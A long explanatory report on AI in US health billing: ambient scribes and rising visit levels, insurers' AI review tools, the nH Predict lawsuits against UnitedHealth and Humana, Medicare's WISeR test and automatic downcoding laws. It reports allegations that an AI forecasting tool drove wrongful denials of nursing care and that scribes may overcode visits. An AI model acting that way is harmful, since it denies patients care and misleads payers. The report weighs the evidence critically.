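Christopher Whaley, a Brown University economist who studies hospital coding, thinks both sides are partly right. In Bot Mutiny's account of the CNBC interview, he said that many of the diagnoses were legitimate and had previously gone unrecorded, while others raised the payment but did not change the patient's care. More accurate software would not settle cases in the second group, such as the earlier example of mild, untreated anaemia.

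### What happens when doctors get a scribe

Unlike the insurers, researchers studying ambient scribes know which doctors had the tool and when they got it. Their results concern office visits, so they can't confirm or refute the claims about hospital DRGs.

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among the other doctors over the same weeks, measuring billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price doctors' services.

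Doctors with an AI scribe billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, that is about $1.30 more per visit and $3,044 more per doctor each year. On the illustrative prices used earlier, the per-visit gain is roughly equal to moving one visit in thirty from level 3 to level 4.

Much of the weekly gain came from additional visits. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week, and a level 3 follow-up carries 1.30 units for the doctor's work alone. Even if all the added visits were level 3, they would account for more than half of the 1.81-unit gain.

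The share of claims with a denial did not change. This is mildly reassuring, but an insurer's acceptance of a code does not prove that the code is accurate.

Adopters and other doctors had followed similar trends before the scribes arrived, which makes the comparison more credible. But doctors volunteered for the tool, and those who did may have been planning to take on more patients anyway. The study compares doctors with and without access to a scribe, and those with access chose when to use it, so the effect on a visit where the scribe was running could be larger than 0.04. Holmgren and colleagues did not review charts, and they leave open whether the increase reflects more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

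A *JAMA* study of five health systems found gains of a similar size. It compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, according to *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, which co-led the study. Scribe users had half a visit more per week and brought in $167 more a month, or about $2,000 a year. They spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation. Only 32% of them used the scribe in more than half of their visits.

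The release links the extra revenue to seeing more patients, so this study is weak evidence either way about visit levels. It shares several authors with the UCSF study, and its lead author sat on an advisory board at Augmedix, a scribe company. Grants from a Wisconsin endowment and a federal health research agency funded it, along with a private gift. The study found only small financial gains, so industry ties seem unlikely to have inflated the result.

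### A much larger estimate

Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect when a network of six hospitals introduced Abridge. After becoming eligible to use it, doctors billed about 35 more work units a month, compared with an increase of about 8 a month (1.81 a week) at UCSF. The paper reports the gain as 21%, but 35 units is about 15% of its stated baseline of 226.8. Doctors became eligible at different times and did not know their dates in advance, which reduces the bias from studying volunteers.

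The paper attributes the increase to five or six more visits a month and about three more visits at level 4 or 5, which do not seem to be enough to explain it. A level 5 follow-up carries 2.80 work units, so adding six of them and moving three existing visits from level 3 to level 5 would add about 21 units. At least 14 of the 35 units would have to come from something else, such as procedures, which the paper doesn't identify. Doctors kept the AI-generated note in only 29% of sessions, which makes such a large effect on their total billing more surprising. The 20% figure would be a poor basis for a national estimate until someone explains the gap.

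Aslim and colleagues state that the shift to higher levels "reflects care that was actually delivered" and not greater coding intensity. They reason that a scribe captures the visit more completely, so visits that doctors used to undercode now get the right level, and that doctors with more time may take on harder cases. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not compare any codes with recordings or charts, so they assumed that the higher codes were accurate. A scribe that wrote up passing remarks as treatment plans would produce the same increase in level 4 visits.

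The claim also conflates whether the codes are accurate with whether billing has risen. If a doctor did level 4 work all along and only now bills for it, the added code is accurate, but coding intensity has still risen and the insurer pays more for the same visit.

For a direct test, researchers would assign scribes at random, record visits with and without them, and ask independent coders to grade each visit from the recording without seeing the bill. The researchers could then compare those grades with the bills to count undercoded and overcoded visits in both groups. Holmgren and colleagues also call for randomized studies, though most clinics don't record visits without a scribe.

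### Six systems and a change in the rules

Trilliant tracked visit levels from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes. The share of visits at level 4 or 5 rose at all six, by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, 80% of new-patient visits were at the top two levels by 2024.

Most of that period came before scribes were common. It also includes January 2021, when new rules for visit levels took effect. Before then, doctors could bill a higher level partly by documenting a longer history and physical examination. Under the new rules, the level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. Doctors could therefore bill the same visit differently without any new software.

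Trilliant had no comparison group, but its national figures can serve as a rough one. Across all doctors' offices, the level 4 share for established patients rose by 6.5 points between 2018 and 2023. The six systems' increase of 7 to 12 points covers one more year and includes level 5, so the two are not exactly comparable. Still, much of the increase at the six systems seems to be part of a national rise.

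The figures from 2021 to 2024 mostly avoid the effect of the rule change, though some doctors may have taken time to adjust. High-level visits by established patients became more common in every category of diagnosis. Their share rose from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental and behavioural disorders, but only from 33.1% to 35.0% for ear diseases. The share fell among new patients with eye diseases. An ageing population alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Scribes might, if they help most in visits with a lot of conversation, but Trilliant did not know which visits had used one.

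The company concludes that AI scribes probably corrected past undercoding, because they follow coding rules more consistently than people do. It argues that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their vendors. But overcoding can happen without fraud, because hospitals that buy similar software from a few vendors could all make the same mistakes, particularly if the vendors tune their products to find revenue.

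In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, called the undercoding explanation a "hunch" and said there was no hard evidence either way. She confirmed that Trilliant's main customers are generally hospitals and health systems. She also said that a visit that used to cost $100 might now cost $130 for the same treatment.

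Trilliant suggests that insurers who suspect overcoding could audit it, since scribes leave a record of every visit. That would work only if someone kept the recording, and the network in the Abridge study deletes its recordings after 30 days.

None of the studies both observed AI use and checked charts, so none can show what share of the codes AI added were correct.

| Study | Who ran or paid for it | AI use observed? | Charts checked? | Result |
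|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wennberg and colleagues | Blue Cross insurers | No, inferred from timing and announcements | At one hospital system, by an insurer | Complex stays up from 46.8% to 59.8% in the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals; under 20% of audited anaemia codes met criteria |
| BCBSA's September analysis, in Niasse | Blue Cross insurers | No, inferred from the spread of AI tools | No | $942 million in added costs over two years |
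| Holmgren and colleagues | UCSF researchers | Yes, access to a scribe | No | 0.04 more RVUs per visit, 1.81 more per week; no change in denials |
| Five-system *JAMA* study, in Mass General Brigham | Public and endowment grants, private gift | Yes, including how often | No | Half a visit more per week; $167 more a month |
| Aslim and colleagues | University economists, with administrative support from Abridge | Yes, eligibility and use | No | 35 more work units a month, or 15% to 21% |
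| Trilliant Health | Data company with mainly hospital customers | Only that each system had announced a scribe | No | High-level visits up 7 to 20 points from 2018 to 2024 |

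## How insurers use AI to review and deny care

Insurers can buy AI tools that check whether a patient meets the insurer's requirements, recommend a decision and draft the letter (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Stanford policy brief, 2026). A person may still make the decision, so a tool's effect depends on who sees its output and what they do with it.

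### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest tool is a fixed rule. The insurer's system compares the codes on a claim with the plan's written policy. If the policy covers a nerve test only for certain diagnoses, the system denies any claim for the test that lacks one of those diagnoses, or sends it to an examiner. Cigna's PxDx system, which matches procedures to diagnoses, is a well-known example. Such a rule is consistent, but it depends entirely on the codes. If a doctor tests for a covered condition but leaves its code off the claim, the claim fails even though the care qualifies.

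Insurers use other models to find claims that break no rule but seem odd. Insurers told state regulators that they use AI to find duplicate claims, unusual billing patterns and possible upcoding, according to a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). Some insurers also use AI to decide which claims an examiner should read.

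Many insurers use or are considering a model that sorts prior authorization requests. The model compares each request and its attached records with the coverage rules, then either approves the request or sends it to a reviewer. One insurer told regulators that its model was meant "NOT to deny authorizations".

A model that can only approve requests may still affect who gets denied. Suppose 100 patients request a knee scan and 80 meet the criteria. The model approves 60 at once and sends 40 to a nurse. Half of those 40 also qualify, but they have to wait because their records were sparse or unusual. If the nurse treats the missing approval as a warning sign, she may deny some qualifying patients she would have approved without the software.

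Forecasting models estimate how long a patient will need to stay in care, based on facts such as age and diagnosis. The insurer's staff can use the estimate to decide when to review the case. The best-documented example is nH Predict, the subject of lawsuits against two large insurers.

Language models turn a medical record, often a set of scanned pages, into a summary for the reviewer or a draft letter to the patient. One insurer in the regulators' survey said its clinicians must review and edit what the software extracts. Others were still exploring the use of AI summaries.

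An AI summary of a patient's record can be accurate but still mislead by leaving something out. If it reports that a patient walked 50 metres with a frame but omits her fall that night, a doctor who reads only the summary may conclude that she is ready to go home. Mello and colleagues worry that summaries give reviewers a preconceived answer. They recommend that a medical professional assess complex requests without reading a summary, though they accept that this would save less time. They are more hopeful about AI-written denial letters, because a clearer explanation makes a denial easier to contest.

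### What the regulators' survey counted

The best figures on how many insurers use these tools come from a survey that 16 states sent to large health insurers in October 2024, with mandatory responses due by January 2025. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, analyzes the responses for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' organization. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 (84%) used AI somewhere in their health insurance business, possibly only for marketing or fraud detection.

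Mello and colleagues report from the survey that 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding whether and how much to pay) and 56% for utilization management, the broader work of reviewing and steering care. These percentages match the survey's counts only if they include insurers that planned to start within a year:

| Area | Already in use | In use or planned within a year |
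|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 insurers (19%) | 34 (37%) |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 41 (44%) |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 (45%) | 52 (56%) |
| Risk adjustment | 29 (31%) | 39 (42%) |

If the insurers kept to their plans, the higher figures are more accurate now than they were then. The lower figure for prior authorization, a total of 18 insurers, may have been too low from the start, because 29 insurers said they already used AI to review authorizations for approval when the regulators asked specifically about plans sold to individuals.

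According to the table, more insurers used AI for risk adjustment than for prior authorization. Risk adjustment in these markets moves money to insurers whose members look sicker, so the finding is consistent with the earlier evidence that insurers look for diagnoses as well as contest them.

Insurers were much more likely to report using AI for approvals than for denials. Of the 76 that sold individual plans, 52 (68%) said they used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review authorization requests for approval, and only 9 (12%) said the same about reviewing them for denial. Only four were already using a denial tool. The pattern was similar for employer plans. But an insurer could truthfully say that it does not use AI to deny care even if its model sends difficult requests to a doctor who then refuses many of them.

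Because the survey counted insurers rather than decisions, it can't show how often a tool leads to a denial or how often that denial is wrong. The regulators also asked only about student plans and comprehensive coverage in which the insurer bears the risk. That excludes Medicare Advantage, where the dispute over nH Predict arose, and the self-funded plans that cover most workers with employer insurance.

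The regulators' definition of AI included generalized linear models, a long-established family of statistical methods, but excluded fixed rules. An insurer could therefore deny thousands of claims using fixed rules and report no AI use, while another could count as an AI user because a regression helped it target advertisements.

Mello and colleagues say that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are. This slightly overstates the problem, since Humphreys reports that 69 of 84 companies did. Mello and colleagues' more serious concern is that a model trained and tested on an insurer's past decisions will score well even if it repeats old wrongful denials. Tests of hospital coding software against human coders have the same weakness.

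### How nH Predict works

An older person who breaks a hip may need several weeks in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. Someone has to decide when that need ends, and the facility and the insurer have opposite financial interests in the decision.

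A company called naviHealth began managing these stays for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, acquired naviHealth through a subsidiary in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company also works for other insurers.

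nH Predict is naviHealth's forecasting tool. According to the plaintiffs' account in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), it compares a patient's age, diagnosis, physical function and living situation with records of six million other patients and produces a target date for discharge. UnitedHealth gives a similar description of the output in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says the tool estimates the length of stay, the amount of therapy, the patient's likely progress, the help they will need at home and the risk that they will return to hospital.

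The company and the plaintiffs disagree about what happens next. UnitedHealth says a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging home care. The coordinator also uses it to help choose when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. At each check, according to the company, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.

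Only a medical director can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

Even on this account, the forecast can affect when a patient loses coverage. Suppose two women are recovering equally well from the same fracture, but the tool forecasts 16 days for one and 24 for the other because the second lives alone. If the coordinator follows the forecasts, she might review the first woman's case on day 14 and the second's on day 22. Both may be borderline on day 14, but only the first risks a denial that day. The coordinator can choose other dates, so this effect depends on how closely staff follow the forecast.

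A forecast based on past patients also reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long the current patient needs to stay. If insurers ended some of those earlier stays too soon, the forecast will tend to be too short.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets limiting how far employees could depart from the forecasts. If that is true, a coordinator would have reason to refer a patient to the medical director because the predicted days had run out, whatever the patient's condition. The medical director might still review the case properly.

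### What the Senate subcommittee found

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the summary in *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

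The timing supports the plaintiffs, but naviHealth brought many reviewers as well as a forecasting tool, and closer review by those staff could have raised the denial rate without any algorithm.

Comparing types of facility would help separate these explanations. UnitedHealth says naviHealth also reviews stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals but doesn't use nH Predict there. If denials rose just as much there, the tool was probably not the main cause, but if they rose only in skilled nursing facilities, the case against it would be much stronger. The lawsuit may not produce this comparison, because the court refused to order UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its policies at facilities where it doesn't use the tool.

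### What the lawsuits allege

Gene Lokken, a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage member, entered the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He was receiving physical therapy by early July. UnitedHealth later denied further coverage, and the plan did not pay for the care he received after that, despite appeals. UnitedHealth admits these facts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

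The estates of Lokken and another member sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the company of using AI in place of medical professionals and of counting on very few patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies the central allegations and any liability. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said the tool serves "as a guide" for families and providers and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

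In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern a promise in the plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. It may never decide whether Lokken or anyone else needed more days of care, so a win for UnitedHealth wouldn't show that its denials were medically right.

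The plaintiffs base their theory of damages on the same promise. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the promised kind of review.

The March 2026 order could settle some of the factual dispute. The court told UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, how much the company expected to save on this care by buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the coordinators, which should help show whether they were pressured to follow the forecasts. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, so the case is unlikely to produce a full independent test of the tool's accuracy.

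In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a timetable under which the case would be ready for trial around December 2027. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defence, gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines. UnitedHealth noted in its answer that month that the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of other members.

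Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky, filed in December 2023. The plaintiffs say Humana knowingly used an inaccurate tool, again nH Predict, and that it caused an "enormous increase" in appeals, according to JD Supra. The judge let the case proceed without requiring the plaintiffs to exhaust Medicare's appeals first, DistilINFO reports. A July 2026 *Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to seek class certification and Humana until January 13, 2027, to respond. The plaintiffs' reply is due in April, so a ruling on the class is unlikely before then. At the time of these orders, neither court had decided whether nH Predict was used to deny care.

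### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the company knew its model, nH Predict, had a 90% error rate. According to Healthcare Dive, that figure refers to the suit's claim that patients who appealed denials linked to the model won more than 90% of the time. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Suppose UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of them and win 180, or 0.18% of all the denials. Nobody would have re-examined the 99,800 that patients didn't appeal, so we could only guess how many of those would have been overturned.

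Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Families may be more willing to appeal when a denial looks plainly wrong, which would make appealed denials wrong more often than average. But illness and paperwork also stop people with good cases from appealing, so we can't assume that the uncontested denials were right. The error rate across all denials could be far below 90% and still be unacceptable.

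A successful appeal is also poor evidence about the accuracy of nH Predict's forecast. An appeal may succeed because the facility sent better records, or because a second doctor weighed the same facts differently. Testing the forecast would mean comparing the lengths of stay it estimated with the number of days patients turned out to need.

Appeals also often succeed across Medicare Advantage. Mello and colleagues cite a study in which plans overturned nearly 82% of the prior authorization denials that were appealed, whatever tools the insurers had used. The 90% figure is a good reason to distrust the denials that patients contested, but it doesn't show that the algorithm made them worse.

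### AI review in traditional Medicare

In January 2026, Medicare began its own test of AI-assisted review, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and runs through 2031. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026), a commentary by a doctor at Wills Eye Hospital with no declared conflicts, describes how the model works.

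The services include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS chose services that have published coverage criteria, are usually elective, and have drawn earlier reports of fraud or waste. It excluded emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay. These services are easier for software to review than nursing-home stays, because checking a knee operation against published criteria is a narrower task than judging whether a frail patient can manage at home.

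A provider can request authorization before the service, or provide the service first and have a private company review the claim before Medicare pays. Under the second option, the patient gets treatment without waiting, but the provider may be paid late or not at all. Bair warns that practices could respond by asking patients for deposits or by dropping the service. Patients would then lose access to care even though the data showed no increase in denials.

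Medicare pays the companies a percentage of the spending they save by reducing wasteful or inappropriate care. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's share is 10%. It would earn $1,000 for recommending against payment for a $10,000 skin substitute, if the refusal counts as a saving, and nothing for approving it. The company therefore has a reason to ask for more documents and to decide doubtful cases against the provider.

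CMS has added safeguards. A licensed clinician, not software alone, must make any recommendation against payment. CMS also adjusts the companies' pay based on how they handle refusals, how often providers win on appeal, how quickly and clearly the companies explain decisions, and whether patients turn to other services or still urgently need care.

These measures should discourage the crudest kinds of over-denial. But the appeals measure works only if providers appeal, and Bair notes that few appeals may simply mean appealing is too much trouble. He also asks CMS to make each company disclose whether its AI extracts information, sorts requests or recommends decisions. Without this disclosure, it will be hard to tell which part of the process caused any savings or harm.

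### The insurers' case

Insurers have a reasonable argument for automation. They approve most prior authorization requests, so much of the delay falls on patients whose care insurers will end up covering. If software can approve the clear cases in seconds, those patients get treated sooner and reviewers have more time for difficult cases. Mello and colleagues, who criticize the industry in other respects, also think clear approvals are well suited to automation. Their main reservation is that there is still little concrete evidence of how well the tools work.

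Approvals are also safer to automate than denials because the insurer or employer pays for a scan the software wrongly approves, while the patient may go without one it wrongly refuses.

Insurers also argue that review prevents wasteful care. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted private plans to help contain Medicare's costs, and that CMS has endorsed utilization management as a way to "reduce inappropriate utilization". Some of the savings come from care that doctors never request because they expect the insurer to refuse, so a low denial rate is compatible with the savings of up to 5% that PHTI cites.

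However, the prospect of a review can also deter care that patients need. A doctor who expects a dispute with the insurer may decide against a scan whether or not the patient needs it, and no denial is recorded because the doctor never asked for approval. Spending would fall in either case, so researchers would have to track the health of patients who went without scans to tell whether needed care was lost.

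## Automatic downcoding as the insurers' response to higher codes

Reviews of scans and nursing stays can change what care a patient gets. Downcoding comes after the care and changes the payment.

Insurers were downcoding claims before ambient scribes were common. In 2021, Anthem began checking claims from doctors who billed at higher levels than their peers, according to *Major insurer reviewing, downgrading some E/M codes for outlier physicians* (Solis, 2021). More insurers have since adopted the practice, and some now partly justify it by citing providers' use of AI.

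### How a visit loses a level

The best-documented policy is Cigna's, known as R49. It covers level 4 and 5 visits by new patients, established patients and patients referred for a consultation. Cigna's system identifies doctors who bill high levels more often than their peers, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026). Cigna then checks whether the main diagnosis and other details on the claim fit the level billed (Cantrell, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, 2025). If Cigna decides they don't, it pays for the visit at one level lower.

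A doctor who disagrees with a cut can fax Cigna the full record of the visit, then appeal if Cigna upholds it. ACAAI's *Changes are coming to Cigna's code review policies*, a notice for allergists, adds that Cigna will remove doctors from the programme if their claims consistently meet the coding guidelines.

In the running example, the doctor billed $130 and the insurer allowed $90, so the doctor has to send the note to recover the other $40. If the patient owes 20% of the bill, the cut saves the patient $8 and the insurer or employer $32. A successful appeal therefore adds $8 to what the patient owes.

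A claim doesn't normally include the visit note, so a claim that lists both conditions looks the same whether the doctor managed the diabetes or only mentioned it. A standard claim also doesn't record how long the visit took, so a long visit about a simple problem can qualify for level 4 and still look overcoded.

### How it differs from a denial or an audit

| Insurer's response | What the insurer first allows on the $130 claim | When someone reads the note |
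|---|---|---|
| Downcoding | $90 | Only if the doctor disputes the cut |
| Full denial | Nothing | Depends on the reason, and on whether the doctor appeals |
| Request for records | Possibly nothing until the insurer decides | Before the insurer decides |
| Audit after payment | $130, with $40 to repay if the note supports only level 3 | During the audit |

The AHA calls downcoding a partial denial, and the financial effect is the same, but the law can treat the two differently. In Maryland, an insurer that suspects a wrong code may refuse part of the payment, explain why and ask for the information it needs, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026). If an audit has found a pattern of improper coding, the insurer may require records with each claim. But an insurer cannot change the code on its own assessment and leave the doctor to prove the original was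 right.

Doctors whose claims are downcoded still get most of the money promptly, so downcoding isn't the worst of these outcomes for them. It helps the insurer mainly because nobody has to read the note unless the doctor objects. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts said it wanted to limit "administratively burdensome manual documentation audits", according to Becker's *BCBS Massachusetts expanding claims reviews to target provider 'overcoding'*.

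### Why peer averages penalize doctors with sicker patients

Suppose the doctors in one specialty bill an average of 45 of every 100 visits at level 4 and the rest at level 3. One of them treats mostly older people with several chronic illnesses. She does level 4 work in 70 of every 100 visits and correctly bills all 70 at that level. A colleague with healthier patients does level 4 work in 30 of every 100 visits but bills 45 at level 4.

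If the insurer downcodes every level 4 visit above the average, the first doctor loses $1,000 (25 × $40), although all her codes were right. The colleague loses nothing, and the insurer overpays him by $600 (15 × $40).

Actual policies are less crude than this, but they have the same problem if they use billing patterns to decide whose claims to question. The American College of Rheumatology told Cigna that a high percentage of rheumatologists' visits should be billed at level 4 or 5 because their patients and the medicines they prescribe are complex. Comparing rheumatologists only with each other would help, but a rheumatologist who takes her colleagues' hardest cases would still stand out.

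Anthem Blue Cross of California proposed comparing doctors whose patients have similar risk scores. This is fairer, but if a doctor records few diagnoses, her patients' scores will be too low and her level 4 visits will look excessive. A doctor whose software finds more diagnoses can make similar patients look sick enough to justify the same level. Comparing doctors this way could therefore protect some of the intensive coders the insurer is worried about.

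Peer comparison also misses increases that all doctors share. If a specialty's average rose from 45 level 4 visits per 100 to 55 because scribes raised all its doctors' numbers together, nobody new would stand out. The method is better suited to finding unusual doctors than to offsetting a general rise in coding.

### Which policies went ahead

Cigna's policy took effect on October 1, 2025. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine announced in *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy* that Cigna had agreed to pause it. But a Cigna spokesperson said it "took effect as planned" except for California HMO plans, according to Becker's *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans*. Cigna's account is more convincing, because the company told Maryland's regulator in December 2025 that it was lowering codes based on its own assessment and leaving doctors to appeal.

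The California pause followed a complaint from the state's medical association, which questioned whether the policy complied with state law on paying claims and disclosing payment terms. The part of the policy affecting those plans was still awaiting state review in March 2026, according to Becker's *How 3 insurers are trying to tighten E/M billing oversight*.

Maryland went further on March 13, 2026, when its regulator issued a consent order that imposed an $80,000 penalty on Cigna and gave the company 30 days from signing to stop automatic reductions. At a reduction of $40 a visit, the penalty equals the amount cut from 2,000 visits.

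The order faulted Cigna's procedure and didn't report any review of charts. An insurer in Maryland could apparently still pay the $90 as a partial denial if it gave its reasons and asked for the note. The doctor would still have to send the record to seek the $40, but would at least know what the insurer was questioning.

The Massachusetts plan began its reviews on November 3, 2025. They cover doctors who consistently bill levels 4 and 5, and the plan may reduce payment if it decides that the billed level doesn't match the severity of the conditions on the claim. Doctors can send more documentation and appeal. The plan expected the reviews to cover 1% to 2% of primary care doctors and 3% to 4% of specialists.

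Anthem Blue Cross of California announced its peer comparison in November 2025, then delayed it until April and again until June 1, 2026, pending state review, according to Becker's *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements*. Under the policy, Anthem could suspend a claim, adjust the payment or ask the doctor to resubmit the claim.

Dai and colleagues report that Aetna Better Health, Aetna's Medicaid business, reviews high-level visits much as Cigna does. Aetna also pays for some hospital admissions at a lower-severity rate, according to Norwood's consultancy newsletter, *Eye on Denials* (2026). Norwood had heard of cases where this payment was lower than the hospital's rate for observing a patient without admitting them, but gave no figures on how often this happened.

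Other insurers have continued to adopt downcoding. Humana and Molina also downcode some office visits, according to an NBC report cited by JUCM, an urgent care journal. JUCM says insurers often rely on outside vendors to make the adjustments. In March 2026, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Illinois announced that it would start downcoding for office and hospital visits on July 1, according to Becker's *BCBS Illinois to tighten E/M billing rules*. In September, Hardy (2026) warned medical practices in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* that more insurers were adopting automatic policies.

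PHTI says insurers have paused, delayed or rescinded several policies after opposition from providers and regulators. In the clearest withdrawal, which did not involve downcoding, Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina dropped a plan to pay less for office visits on the same day as a minor procedure, less than two months after announcing it in 2024. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan narrowed a similar policy before its planned start in May 2026, exempting visits tied to major surgery. Opponents of downcoding have mostly won delays, state restrictions and, according to AASM's *States challenge private insurer E/M downcoding*, exemptions for members of some professional societies.

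### Who should pay for checking the code

The insurers argue that high-level visits have become more common without a matching increase in care. The Massachusetts plan says its average cost per office visit has risen 30% since 2021, and attributes part of the increase to higher visit levels and to tools such as AI scribes, which vendors promote as a way to "improve coding". The earlier studies did find that billing shifted upwards, but the 30% figure doesn't show how many codes were wrong. The plan also lost $223.6 million in 2024, so it had reason to cut spending whatever caused the increase.

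Insurers also say the cuts are narrow and reversible. Cigna said its policy would not affect nearly 99% of the providers in its network, or 97% of those who bill level 4 and 5 visits. Those figures are hard to square with PHTI's description of "across-the-board" downcoding. But they count providers, and the affected providers are chosen because they bill many high-level visits, so the share of high-level claims at risk could be larger than 3%.

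The insurers' best argument for automatic downcoding is that if they had to read every chart before questioning a $40 difference, the reading could cost more than it saved, and some doctors could overcode without much risk.

Finding and sending the record costs doctors money too, so some correctly coded visits will probably stay underpaid.

Doctors also object that they can't tell what would satisfy the insurer. In August 2025, the American Medical Association asked Cigna to rescind R49, arguing in a letter that it conflicts with the coding guidelines (AMA 2025). The orthopaedic surgeons' association, AAOS, complained that a downcoding policy didn't explain how the insurer would make its decisions, and led 20 other specialty societies in writing to federal regulators. Its *Downcoding Action Guide* (2026) also warns that doctors might start billing too low to avoid cuts.

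### What the states did

More than a dozen states introduced bills on downcoding in 2026, according to the AMA advocacy update *June 18, 2026* (2026). Indiana, Virginia and Illinois passed such bills.

The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1944* was stricter than any of these. It would have banned automated downcoding and required a doctor in the same specialty to review the clinical information before lowering a code. The bill almost certainly failed. The session ended on May 15, and a summary by the state's osteopathic doctors, MAOPS (2026), lists no downcoding measure among the bills that passed. The AMA's June update also doesn't list Missouri among the states that acted. Another part of the bill, a ban on time limits for anaesthesia payments, passed in a broader health care bill.

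The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 173* (2026) would have required a physician to make downcoding decisions, or a "clinical peer" under an amendment proposed in January. The restrictions that became law were in *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026), which took effect on July 1.

The Indiana law bars insurers from using AI or another automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding "based on medical necessity" unless a person reviews the medical record. That wording may not cover the $40 dispute, in which the insurer accepts that the visit was necessary and questions only its level. The law also forbids downcoding based solely on a diagnosis code, but an insurer that uses the doctor's billing pattern as well might comply.

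Other parts of the law are more likely to help doctors. Insurers must give a specific reason for each cut, allow at least 180 days for an appeal and let providers appeal similar claims in batches. The law also bars providers from using an automated tool to submit a claim unless a person involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. That could limit the "autonomous" coding some vendors sell.

Virginia lets software make the initial decision to downcode a claim, but the *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) require the software to follow correct coding standards and consider all relevant patient data on the claim. A person must decide any dispute. Doctors can combine disputes only when they involve the same patient, which won't help much if the insurer has downcoded one visit for each of 200 patients.

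The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* lets software flag claims but requires a person to make or review every downcoding decision. That person initially needs to consider only the information the doctor included with the claim. If the doctor disputes the downcoding, a reviewer must examine the medical records. The AMA's update describes the bill as a ban on automated downcoding tools, which overstates its restrictions.

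The governor signed the Illinois law on July 10, according to HCC Buddy's *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until January 2028. It also excludes self-insured employer plans.

### How many cuts are correct

No insurer or regulator appears to have published how many downcoded visits were originally coded correctly. Maryland's regulator didn't even know how many residents Cigna's policy had affected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*.

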